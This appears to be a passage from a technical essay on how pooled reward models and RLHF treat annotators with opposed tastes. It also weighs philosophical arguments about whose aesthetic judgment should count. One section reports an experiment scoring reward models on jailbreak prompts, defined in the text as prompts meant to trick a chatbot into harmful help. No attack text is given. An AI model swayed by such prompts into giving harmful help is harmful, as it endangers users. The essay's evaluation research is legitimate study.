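Repeated comparisons also show whether a group shares one taste. In the example, a member of group A would make the same choice twice 68% of the time, and two members would agree equally often because all members have the same preferences. If members repeated their own choices much more often than they agreed with each other, their tastes would differ in stable ways. Leder's study of paintings found such a gap, with rates of roughly 76% and 56%.

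### A procedure for finding the groups

**Repeat some comparisons.** A developer can show each annotator about 20 pairs again after a week, half of them with the sides swapped, along with a few pairs in which one passage is garbled. These checks separate several of the explanations:

| Explanation | Same pair again | Sides swapped | One passage garbled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable taste | Usually the same passage | Usually the same passage | Rejects the garbled passage |
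| Reversed scale | Usually the same passage | Usually the same passage | Appears to choose the garbled passage |
| Side habit | Usually the same passage | Usually the other passage | Chooses either, depending on the side |
| Reads, but has no preference | Either passage | Either passage | Rejects the garbled passage |
| Does not read | Either passage | Either passage | Chooses either |

A preference for length and an unusual reading of the question both look like stable taste in this table. The developer needs the balanced pairs and the narrower questions to detect either.

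**Build the agreement matrix.** The next step is to calculate the percent agreement for every two people, double it and subtract one. For two members of each group in the example, the expected scores are:

| | Group A, first | Group A, second | Group B, first | Group B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A, first** | – | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| **Group A, second** | 0.36 | – | −0.24 | −0.24 |
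| **Group B, first** | −0.24 | −0.24 | – | 0.16 |
| **Group B, second** | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.16 | – |

In real data the rows come in no useful order, so the developer uses a clustering algorithm to put people with similar scores next to each other. Opposed communities then appear as blocks of positive scores with negative scores between them, while communities with unrelated tastes have scores near zero between them. The algorithm has to keep the minus signs, unlike relational class analysis, which would put exact opposites in the same group.

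A developer can also fit a statistical model that allows for several communities. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) describes one that assigns each person to one of several sets of shared beliefs and corrects for people who use only the ends of a rating scale or favour one end. But its scale correction is always positive, so it can't correct for a reversed scale. The model could put someone who misread the scale in a separate community, so the developer should check the garbled pairs first.

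Clustering algorithms return groups even when people's answers are random. The developer should therefore keep everyone in their assigned group and measure agreement again on new comparisons. If the groups are real, the new figures should be close to 68%, 58% and 38%. If the groups arose by chance, the difference between within-group and between-group agreement will mostly disappear.

Other genres are also worth testing. Groups that disagree about ornament in fantasy might agree about it in travel writing or love letters. They would still be opposed communities for fantasy, but a developer could not use their group labels to predict what they want from other writing.

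### Why few majority cycles do not rule out factions

This procedure requires many annotators who have judged many of the same comparisons. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler test that works with only five people per item. They asked two teams of five professional designers to rank images from four generators. Between them, the teams ranked images on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each criterion. All five members of a team ranked every image in that team's set.

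The researchers calculated three statistics. The first is Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It therefore has the same scale as the scores in the agreement matrix. The second is the average size of the majority when the five designers vote on two images. The third is how often the majority votes form a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer image X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

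If everyone ranked the images at random, about 21% of prompts would contain a cycle. Zhu and colleagues argue that even a weak shared ranking would make cycles rarer than this, while factions with different rankings would make them more common. They found cycles in 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and concluded that the designers had no factions. They therefore recommend training a single reward model rather than a mixture of several.

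But two factions produce no cycles if the members of each faction rank the images identically. Among five people, at least three belong to the same faction. Those three win every vote, so the majority's preferences match their ranking, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. This is true for any two rankings, including exact opposites. Random errors by individual members would add some cycles, but two factions with strong preferences should still produce a low rate of them.

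The other two statistics don't solve the problem. Suppose half of a population ranks the images one way, the other half ranks them in reverse, and a researcher draws five people at random for each prompt:

| Split between the factions | Probability | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1/16 | 1.0 |
| 4 to 1 | 5/16 | 0.2 |
| 3 to 2 | 10/16 | −0.2 |

Weighted by these probabilities, the average τ is exactly 0, the same as for coin-flipping. The majorities are also the same sizes as with coin-flipping, 69% on average. (The paper's table of reference values gives 62.5%, but that is the probability of a three-to-two split.) Comparing the full distribution of τ with chance would show that the rankings were not random. By Zhu and colleagues' reasoning, the lack of cycles would then point to a weak shared ranking, although half the population wants the reverse of what the other half wants.

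Three factions can produce cycles. For example, five people might rank three images like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | X | Y | Z |
| Two people | Y | Z | X |
| One person | Z | X | Y |

Majority preferences can form a cycle, as when X beats Y by three votes to two, Y beats Z by four to one, and Z beats X by three to two. Frequent cycles can be a sign of factions, but their absence doesn't rule factions out.

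Zhu and colleagues may still be right that their designers did not form two evenly matched camps, because average τ was positive for every criterion, between 0.10 and 0.22. If three designers had opposed the other two, average τ would have been negative, assuming designers agreed within each camp as strongly as they disagreed across camps. A single designer opposed to the rest is harder to rule out, because four designers who agree perfectly and a fifth who ranks everything in reverse have an average τ of 0.2.

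One designer stands out in the team that judged aesthetics. On each of the team's five criteria, the pair who disagreed most included this designer. If the designers were interchangeable, the chance of this happening to at least one of them would be only about 5%. In the other team, one designer was in the pair who disagreed most on three of four criteria, but that would happen to someone by luck about 75% of the time.

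The designer who agrees least with the others does not necessarily have opposed taste. Only a clearly negative average τ between that designer and the others would be evidence of opposition. Across the aesthetics team's criteria, average τ was about 0.13. That is consistent with an outlier whose rankings were unrelated to the others' (an average τ of 0) while the other four designers agreed at 0.22. It is equally consistent with an outlier who had an average τ of −0.15 with the others while they agreed at 0.32.

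If the outlier's value were near zero, this designer might have a stable private taste or might have ranked carelessly. Zhu and colleagues found no contradictions within any designer's own comparisons of the four images, whereas random clicking would produce a contradiction in 62.5% of prompts. This suggests that the outlier wasn't clicking at random, unless the software prevented contradictions by stopping once the designer's ranking was settled. Asking the designer to rank some of the images again would provide better evidence. Zhu and colleagues suggest weighting designers by how much they agree with the rest, but this would reduce the influence of a careful dissenter as well as a careless one.

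### Why one dominant factor does not mean one culture

Anthropologists have a better-known test for whether people share a standard. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, wanted to help a researcher who questions members of an unfamiliar culture without knowing the right answers or who knows them. Their cultural consensus theory assumes that person $i$ knows the culture's answer to any question with probability $D_i$, called competence, and otherwise guesses. For questions with two possible answers, two people then agree with probability

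$$D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{2}.$$

Doubling this and subtracting one leaves $D_i D_j$, so each pair's score in the agreement matrix is the product of their competences. With three or more people, the researcher can work out everyone's competence from the matrix, then infer the culture's answers by giving more weight to more competent people.

The method works well on facts. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students a general-knowledge test of 40 true-or-false questions. They estimated each student's competence without using the answer key, and the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. They also inferred the right answer to every question but one, which most of the students got wrong.

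To check that people share one set of answers, researchers calculate the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each underlying factor accounts for. A person's loading on a factor shows how strongly and in which direction the factor is related to that person's answers. For a group to count as a single culture, Romney and colleagues require the first eigenvalue to be several times as large as the second and everyone's loading on the first factor to be positive. The students met both conditions, with first and second eigenvalues of 13.95 and 2.71.

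In another of the paper's cases, people in a Guatemalan town agreed about which of 27 diseases were contagious, but not about which needed "hot" or "cold" remedies. For the remedies, the first two factors accounted for similar shares of the variation, 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative loadings on the first. To check whether there were two cultures, the researchers analysed the 12 people with positive loadings separately. Those 12 did not share a single set of answers either, so the researchers concluded that there was no coherent set of beliefs about remedies.

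Later researchers often reduced the two conditions to a rule of thumb that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes this ratio as a check that the questions have a single answer key. Two sets of judgments about art had ratios of 2.7 and 8.9. Two groups of students answering questions about state capitals had ratios of 2.8 and 2.6, so they failed the test even though those questions did have a single answer key.

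The opposite mistake is more serious for a study of taste, because groups with exactly opposed preferences easily pass the test. Suppose each member of group A is assigned 0.6 and each member of group B is assigned −0.4, and the matrix score for two people is the product of their numbers. Two members of A then score $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, while a member of A and a member of B score $0.6 \times (-0.4) = -0.24$. With 50 people in each group and enough comparisons to remove sampling error, the first eigenvalue is 26.7 and the second is 0.84, a ratio of about 32, which is more than ten times the threshold.

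If group B reversed all its choices, so that everyone leaned towards the ornate passage, the negative scores in the matrix would become positive but the eigenvalues would stay the same. No threshold for the ratio can therefore tell one community from two opposed ones. The difference appears only in the loadings, which all have the same sign if there is one community and have opposite signs if there are two opposed groups.

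Romney and colleagues required all loadings to be positive, which would catch this. They also warned that their model assumes shared beliefs and that "preference" data need other models. Not everyone who uses the method today checks the signs. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer moral dilemmas as four different people from each of 20 countries. They treated a ratio above 3 as evidence that each country's four personas shared one set of values. The ratio alone did not establish that conclusion, but it is probably right here because the personas split on only about one dilemma in ten.

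Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, go further and remove the signs of people's loadings. They compared language models' answers with those of people in ten countries, using the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They estimated each person's competence by dividing the absolute value of that person's loading by a value near the top of the range, which gives scores between about 0 and 1. They then averaged people's answers, weighted by competence, to find each country's consensus.

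Applied to the example, this method would give members of group A a competence of 1 and members of group B about 0.67. The weighted average of how often the groups choose the ornate passage is then

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.67 \times 0.3}{1 + 0.67} \approx 0.6.$$

The "consensus" is a mild liking for ornament, and members of group B appear fairly knowledgeable about a shared taste that they reject. If group B opposed ornament as strongly as group A favoured it, everyone would have a competence of 1 and the consensus would be 0.5, which matches neither group's taste.

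Pothugunta and Lalor write that highly divergent answers produce a low ratio of eigenvalues. That is true when people disagree in many unrelated ways, but not when they form two opposed camps. Whether this problem affected their results depends on how many respondents had negative loadings. Negative loadings are plausible for questions about religion or ethics. A developer who uses the method can avoid the problem by checking the signs of the loadings before taking absolute values. If many are positive and many are negative, the developer should split people by sign and test the two groups on new comparisons.

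## What a pooled reward model learns from opposed groups

A developer can train a pooled reward model on the choices of opposed groups without ever checking for such groups. Each group's influence on the scores then depends on how many labels, or recorded choices, it supplied.

### Labels as votes

If the network is flexible enough, training brings its prediction for a pair into line with the share of labels on each side. Suppose group A supplies a fraction $w$ of the labels in the plain and ornate example, and group B supplies the rest. The ornate passage then wins a share of

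$$0.8w + 0.3(1 - w) = 0.3 + 0.5w.$$

With equal numbers of labels from the two groups, this share is 55%, which corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. The ornate passage scores lower once group A supplies less than 40% of the labels. This threshold is below half because group A's rate of choosing the ornate passage is 30 points above 50%, while group B's is only 20 points below.

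Annotators who judge more pairs have more influence on the reward model. If each group has 50 people, but members of A judge 60 pairs each and members of B judge 100, group A supplies only 37.5% of the labels. The reward model then scores plain prose higher than ornate prose, although it would have done the opposite if everyone had judged the same number of pairs.

The same calculation applies to the expert and general readers, who chose the prompted AI text 26.7% and 57.4% of the time. Pooled labels favour the human text once experts give more than about 24% of the judgments. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 19 judgments by general readers for every three by experts, so experts gave about 14%. A reward model trained on all the judgments would have favoured the AI text by 53% to 47%. With the same preferences but seven experts per pair instead of three, it would have favoured the human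 text.

The tipping point also depends on which AI model wrote the text. Experts would need to give about 28% of the judgments to tip the result against GPT-4o's excerpts, and about 59% to tip it against Claude's. General readers were evenly split over Gemini's excerpts, so the experts' preference would decide the result however few of them took part.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues suggests that a real reward model behaves in a similar way. They used a public dataset of chatbot answers in which annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, two criteria that can conflict as two groups can. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that a reward model couldn't infer the criterion from the type of prompt. They then tested three reward models on 187 pairs, each with one safe and one harmful answer to a jailbreak,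 a prompt written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

| Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

On the jailbreaks, where the criteria conflict, the pooled model fell about halfway between the other two. On ordinary requests, it did nearly as well as the model trained only on helpfulness. The harmlessness labels probably had little effect there in either direction, since a model trained only on them agreed with the helpfulness labels no more often than chance.

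### How optimisation magnifies a small lead

Reinforcement learning can turn a gap of 0.2 into an almost complete takeover. As in the earlier example of a 75-to-25 split, training multiplies the original model's odds by the annotators' odds raised to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the original model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers usually set $\tau$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.05, the power is 20, which turns odds of 55 to 45 into about 55 to 1. The table shows the result for a model that began with an even mix of plain and ornate passages:

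| Labels from group A | Labels choosing ornate | Ornate passages after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 2% |
| 38% | 49% | 31% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 42% | 51% | 69% |
| 50% | 55% | 98% |
| 100% | 80% | Almost 100% |

Collecting equal numbers of labels from both groups therefore produces nearly the same writing as asking group A alone. Cutting group A's share of the labels from 50% to 30% makes almost all of the writing plain.

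With a stronger penalty of $\tau = 0.1$, the model writes ornate passages 88% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model produce only the majority's choice.

The result also depends on how often the original model wrote in each style. If it wrote ornate passages only 1% of the time, the same gap and a $\tau$ of 0.05 would raise that to just 36%. Xiao and colleagues show that this dependence remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In two small language models, they found that one of two responses to a prompt often had nearly all the probability before reinforcement learning began. They suspect this is due to differences in length, because each extra word makes a particular text less probable. Whole styles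 may be more evenly balanced, since a style's frequency is the sum of the probabilities of many passages.

These figures apply to the end point of training. Developers can reduce the distortion by stopping earlier, but Xiao and colleagues note that the model is still moving towards the same distorted target.

Magnifying a majority can also help. Slocum and colleagues observe that when people disagree only through random error, it works like a majority vote and filters out mistakes. They trained on a dataset in which annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite work attributing much of this disagreement to noise. But when groups have opposed tastes, the same effect removes one group's taste from the output.

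### The Borda count

With only two styles, the one that wins more labels gets the higher score, but with three or more, a style can win every head-to-head vote and still come second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when differences between people are hidden, pooled Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average probability of beating the alternatives.

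The proof is short. At the best fit, moving any single score up or down cannot reduce the loss. If annotators compare all outputs equally often, this means that for every output $x$,

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \sum_{y \neq x} P(x \text{ beats } y).$$

The left side adds up the reward model's predicted win rates for $x$, and the right side adds up the real ones. Raising $r(x)$ raises the left side, so an output that wins more often must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation back to Zermelo. The result assumes unlimited data and a network that can give each output any score.

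One of Siththaranjan's examples is easy to adapt to prose by adding a lightly ornamented style:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Ornate | Light | Plain |
| 30% | Light | Plain | Ornate |
| 10% | Plain | Light | Ornate |

Ornate prose wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two styles, so it averages 60%. Light prose wins only 40% of its comparisons with ornate prose but 90% of those with plain prose, so it averages 65%. Plain prose averages 25%. The reward model therefore scores light prose highest, about 0.15 above ornate prose, and predicts that light prose beats ornate prose 54% of the time, though the true rate is 40%. With $\tau = 0.05$ and an even starting mix of the three styles, the trained model writes light prose about 95% of the time.

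Ornate prose is the Condorcet winner here because it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select a Condorcet winner among the Borda count's known weaknesses. But light prose also has a good claim to be chosen, because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours widely acceptable options over ones that people either love or hate. Critics of the rule object that this gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones.

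The winner also depends on which passages the developer includes. Light prose does best against plain prose, so it ranks first only if plain passages make up more than a quarter of those compared. Below a quarter, ornate prose ranks first. A language model that generates many near-copies of one plain passage could therefore determine whether light or ornate prose ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to passages with many close neighbours, though someone must still decide which passages count as close.

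Many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. If enough people judge each pair, ornate prose wins both of its contests and gets the highest score. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. The same annotators can therefore produce a different winner depending on how the developer prepares their labels.

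Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who understand the Borda count can exploit it. In the example, people who love ornate prose could pretend to prefer plain passages to light ones. If slightly more than a tenth of all annotators did this, ornate prose would overtake light prose.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the reward model's score also depends on the choice of comparisons, label model and loss. The same is true of direct preference optimization, which also does not settle whose preferences should count.

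Halpern and colleagues later reported that pooling can also lead a reward model to rank two outputs in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better. This can happen when the model is restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that best fit the others may reverse the order everyone agreed on.

Other researchers have studied how much utility, meaning the value people get from the outputs, pooled training can lose. They measure the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the trained model achieves. When people choose very consistently and there is no KL penalty, this ratio is at least about twice as large for pooled training as for Nash learning, the best method that uses one anonymous comparison per person. Nash learning looks for a model whose outputs are preferred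 at least half the time to those of any other model, without giving each output a single score.

### Compromise or takeover

Light prose won in the last example because most people preferred it to their least favourite style. Whether pooling produces such a compromise depends on how quickly people's enjoyment falls as a passage moves away from their ideal.

Suppose ornament is measured from 0 for plain prose to 1 for fully ornate prose. Group A's ideal is 1, group B's is 0, and each group supplies half the labels. A reader's utility might be $-d^2$ or $-\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the distance between a passage and the reader's ideal. With $-d^2$, readers hardly mind a small departure from their ideal but mind a large one much more. With $-\sqrt{d}$, they already mind a small departure a lot, and each further step matters less.

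When differences in utility are small, the logistic function is almost a straight line, so the pooled score is close to the average utility:

| Amount of ornament | Average utility with $-d^2$ | Average utility with $-\sqrt{d}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.71 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If utility is $-d^2$, pooling produces a compromise: the half-ornate passage scores highest. This compromise shifts gradually as the groups' shares of the labels change. With 60% of the labels from group A, the highest-scoring amount of ornament is 0.6.

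If utility is $-\sqrt{d}$, the half-ornate passage scores lowest, and the group with more labels gets its ideal passage. If group A provides 60% of the labels, $\tau = 0.05$, and the model starts out writing the three passages equally often, the trained model writes the fully ornate one about 97% of the time.

Even a compromise may please nobody much. In the experiment on visual complexity, the average of two opposite groups' preferences peaked at medium complexity, which neither group liked best. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) warns that if 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, pooling makes the model direct. Gârbacea also warns that a pooled score can fall between clusters of users and represent none of them. Pooling can produce either a majority win or a compromise, but the two outcomes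 require differently shaped preferences.

To find a compromise, a reward model also needs suitable data and a score that can be highest for moderate ornament. If annotators see only plain and fully ornate passages, their choices don't show whether they would have liked something in between. If the score can only rise or only fall as ornament increases, it will be highest at one extreme, even when most people would accept the middle.

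### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

Anonymous choices can't show whether a near-even result comes from conflict or from indifference, as in the earlier example of a 50-50 vote. The pooled score has the same limit, because the gap would also be 0.2 if everyone picked the ornate passage 55% of the time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

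Gârbacea goes further, writing that a pooled reward model can't distinguish full agreement from an even split. This claim is too strong, because unanimous choices produce a large reward gap and an even split produces none.

If each person supplies one anonymous label, collecting more labels doesn't help a developer tell whether everyone has the same 55% preference or people are split into groups A and B. Recording two choices by each person, on different pairs, does. If everyone had the same 55% preference, 50.5% of people would choose the same style both times. With groups A and B, 63% would.

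Two choices per person show that tastes differ, but they may not show how. The 55% and 63% would also arise if four in five people chose the ornate passage 67.5% of the time and the rest chose it 5% of the time. In that population, a large majority mildly likes ornament and a small minority strongly dislikes it, which might call for a different decision. A third choice per person would help distinguish the two populations, but a developer would need many annotators because the difference is small: 27% of people would choose the ornate passage all three times with groups A and B, compared with 25% in the other population.

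Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full mix of preferences, but the models assume a particular relationship between an output's features and its utility. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that requires rankings of three or more responses. Such a ranking also gives the developer several comparisons known to come from the same person.

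Even linked choices may not show how strongly people feel. In another example adapted from Siththaranjan, plain prose has a utility of 0 for everyone. In one population, ornate prose has a utility of 3 for half the people and −1 for the rest, so its average is 1. In another, the values are 1 and −3, so the average is −1. If people always choose what they value more, half of each population picks the ornate passage every time. The two populations therefore produce identical data, although ornate prose has the higher average utility only in the first.

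Strength of feeling matters most when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Pooled training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves the majority a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college.

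A reward model can predict a spread of utilities for each output as well as an average, but comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of these predictions. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. They prove that two extra labels per output can determine the scale if these labels record whether the output passes a low and a high threshold of quality. In their experiments, they took the labels from existing reward models and AI judges, whose scores may already reflect the pooled tastes of other people.

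## Deciding whose taste the model should serve

A reward model trained on pooled labels favours the tastes of whichever groups supplied enough of the labels, so it serves some audience even if the developer never chose one. The developer can instead name a target audience, the people whose preferences the reward model should represent, before collecting any data.

A developer can't use agreement scores to decide whose taste the model should serve. In the example of the plain and ornate passages, kappa is 0.36 within group A and 0.16 within group B, but only because A likes ornament more strongly than B dislikes it. Serving the more consistent group would reward uniformity, which can come from a shared background as well as from good judgment. The philosopher Curt Ducasse held in *Tastes Cannot Be Disputed* that even choosing a standard for judging art expresses a personal preference. Still,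 the choice need not be arbitrary, because philosophers have argued over who judges art best, and some of their arguments lead to predictions that experiments can check.

### Hume's case for experts

The classic argument for experts comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who takes the joint verdict of the best judges as the standard in *Of the Standard of Taste*. He argues that some people must have better taste than others, since anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem absurd. In such clear cases, he says, nobody believes the opposite view, that every feeling about art is right because a feeling refers to nothing outside itself.

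Hume illustrates good judgment with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The two men had noticed something real that everyone else missed.

Hume's ideal judge has this delicacy along with good sense, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Practice matters because a first reading is hurried and confused, so a judge should read a work more than once. Hume adds that "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first but soon grows dull. Comparison matters because someone who has seen only crude paintings may admire them greatly. If Hume is right, an annotator who reads one short excerpt might enjoy a flourish that a practised reader finds tiresome.

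But Hume also limits what experts can settle. To be free from prejudice, critics must put themselves in the position of the work's intended audience, so an expert who marks down a bedtime story for lacking ambiguity is judging badly. Hume also considers some differences of taste blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some people like simplicity and others like ornament, and he thinks no standard can decide between them.

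On Hume's account, then, experts can reject bad prose, whether ornate or plain, but they can't say whether group A or group B is right. They may have a little more authority over extreme cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes one scholar's view that Hume's remarks on poetry imply a rule against excessive ornament.

The encyclopedia also describes a well-known objection that the definition is circular if good critics are the people who like the best art and the best art is whatever good critics like. Identifying critics by Hume's five qualities avoids the circle, but then somebody has to judge whether a critic is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons. Hume replies that these are questions of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. A writing degree is reasonable evidence of practice and comparison, but little evidence that someone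 is free of prejudice.

### Why other readers should care

Even if a developer could find ideal critics, it is not obvious why anyone else should care what they like. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson has tried to explain why. According to Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Levinson holds that a work's aesthetic value is its capacity to give ideal critics rewarding experiences. These critics can fully appreciate the masterpieces that have stood the test of time, so their preferences point other people towards greater rewards than those people now get. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, a blog post that builds on Levinson, says people want a standard so that they can predict which works will please them most.

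This argument supports using expert taste as the standard only for readers whose own taste will develop. Someone who wants a story for one train journey gains nothing from pleasures that take years of practice to acquire. Even committed readers may struggle to use the standard. Kieran (2008) argues in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* that character and life history shape how people appreciate art, so they are unlikely to know reliably how an ideal version of themselves would respond.

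In *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste* (2010), Levinson acknowledges a tension between the idea that some art is better than other art and the importance of personal taste. If everyone perfected their taste, everyone might end up liking the same things. According to Riggle's *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (2013), Levinson's main reply is that ideal critics can still differ over works they consider equally good.

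Riggle thinks losing attachments is the more serious problem. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead but is fairly indifferent to Mozart. If Oliver trained himself to appreciate everything as an ideal critic would, he might lose his particular bond with the works that matter most to him. Levinson's argument gives Oliver a reason to consider expert advice, but it doesn't entitle a developer to decide for him.

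### Discernment or shared schooling

Sociologists in Bourdieu's tradition instead explain expert taste as the result of training that teaches people to recognise and display what their social circle approves of. Both explanations fit the finding that readers with writing degrees agreed more about quality (kappa 0.41) than general readers did (kappa 0.08). Experts might agree because they notice the same real qualities or because they had similar teachers.

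The experts in that experiment had similar teachers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that all 28 lived in the United States and that 27 had attended or were attending leading writing programmes, such as those at Iowa, Michigan and Columbia. They cite the critic Mark McGurl, who found that such programmes favoured the slogan "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s, then "find your voice" in the following decades. The experts' emphasis on narrative voice suggests that teaching shaped their criteria, although good teaching could also help people notice real differences.

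To show that experts are discerning, a developer needs a fact that confirms what they noticed, like the key in the barrel. Scores from the AI detector Pangram don't provide one, because they are little more than a label for who wrote the text. Pangram flagged almost all the prompted AI excerpts and none of the human ones. In the analysis by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a rise in an excerpt's score from 0 to 1 divided experts' odds of choosing it by about 7.5 and multiplied general readers' odds by about 1.8. These figures match the odds ratios for AI against human text, which were 0.13 (about $1/7.5$) for experts and 1.82 for general readers.

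A developer could better test whether experts notice more than other readers by adding a small contradiction to half the passages, such as a candle that burns in a room already described as dark, and recording who notices. If experts noticed more often, that would show they have delicacy in Hume's sense, but not that other readers ought to mind the contradiction.

Another test is to compare the judgements of experts from different traditions, such as graduates of American writing programmes, editors of popular romance, and English-language writers trained in India. If expert agreement comes from discernment, experts should agree about as much across these groups as within them. If it comes from schooling, they should agree highly within each group and much less across groups. Even high agreement across groups wouldn't fully rule out schooling, because writers in many countries study some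 of the same classics.

### Whether experience changes people's minds

If Hume is right, general readers should move towards expert preferences as they gain experience. Most experiments that bear on this use pictures, and they have to account for the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2003 study in which the psychologist James Cutting briefly showed students famous and lesser-known Impressionist paintings, the lesser-known ones four times as often. These students later chose the lesser-known paintings more often than other students did. Cutting concluded that exposure explains a great deal about which works become classics. Experts might likewise prefer the works their courses showed them most often.

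Meskin and colleagues tested whether exposure also makes people like bad art more. They used paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work critics have called kitsch. According to the University of Leeds press release *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, over 100 students took part, and those in the experimental group saw some paintings once and others four or five times during classes. Students liked Kinkade's paintings less after repeated exposure, as one would expect from Hume's remark about superficial beauty. The press release quotes one of the researchers as saying that students came to like Millais more, but the team's article says only that the decline did not occur for Millais.

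Two painters are not enough to establish a rule, because their work differs in subject, colour and period as well as quality. The researchers considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as examples of bad art in a follow-up, but dropped them after growing to like them. If researchers discard every supposedly bad picture they come to like, their experiment can't show that bad art sometimes grows on people.

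Exposure can also change taste without teaching anyone about art. *Taste in Art* (Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2017) found that people rated all the abstract pictures in the study higher after a lecture on art history. A lecture with microscope images of stained tissue raised ratings for some of the same pictures, while a lecture on town history without images raised none. So if general readers came to like what experts like, that alone would not prove their judgment had improved.

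Thinking about a work may change people's taste more than seeing it does. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, inexperienced viewers came to like difficult portraits more after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after just becoming familiar with them. Brief teaching has had less effect. In *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* (van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher, 2015), 20 of the 40 novices watched a half-hour video about portraits and abstract art. Afterwards, their ratings of beauty and liking did not differ significantly from those of the untrained novices or the 20 experts. With groups this small, the result is compatible with a modest effect or none.

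These experiments measured how much people liked pictures, not whether their rankings moved closer to those of experts. For prose, a developer could randomly assign general readers to read either plain or ornate fiction for several months, then have everyone compare new passages. If familiarity drives taste, each group should come to prefer the style it has read. If ornate prose offers only superficial beauty, the group reading it should tire of it. The best evidence for discernment would be both groups moving towards the experts' choices.

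The readers should not rate anything during those months. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* suggests that repetition tends to raise liking when people view first and judge later, but to lower ratings when they judge continuously.

### Expert consensus as a definition

Psychologists who study creativity often use expert agreement as their standard. In the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, a product counts as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Experts work alone and without a list of criteria, rating each poem or collage relative to the others in the set rather than to an outside ideal. Researchers then average the ratings and check how reliable the average is.

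A reliable average does not require much agreement between individuals. If the typical correlation between two judges is $\rho$, the expected correlation between the averages of two panels of $k$ judges each is

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

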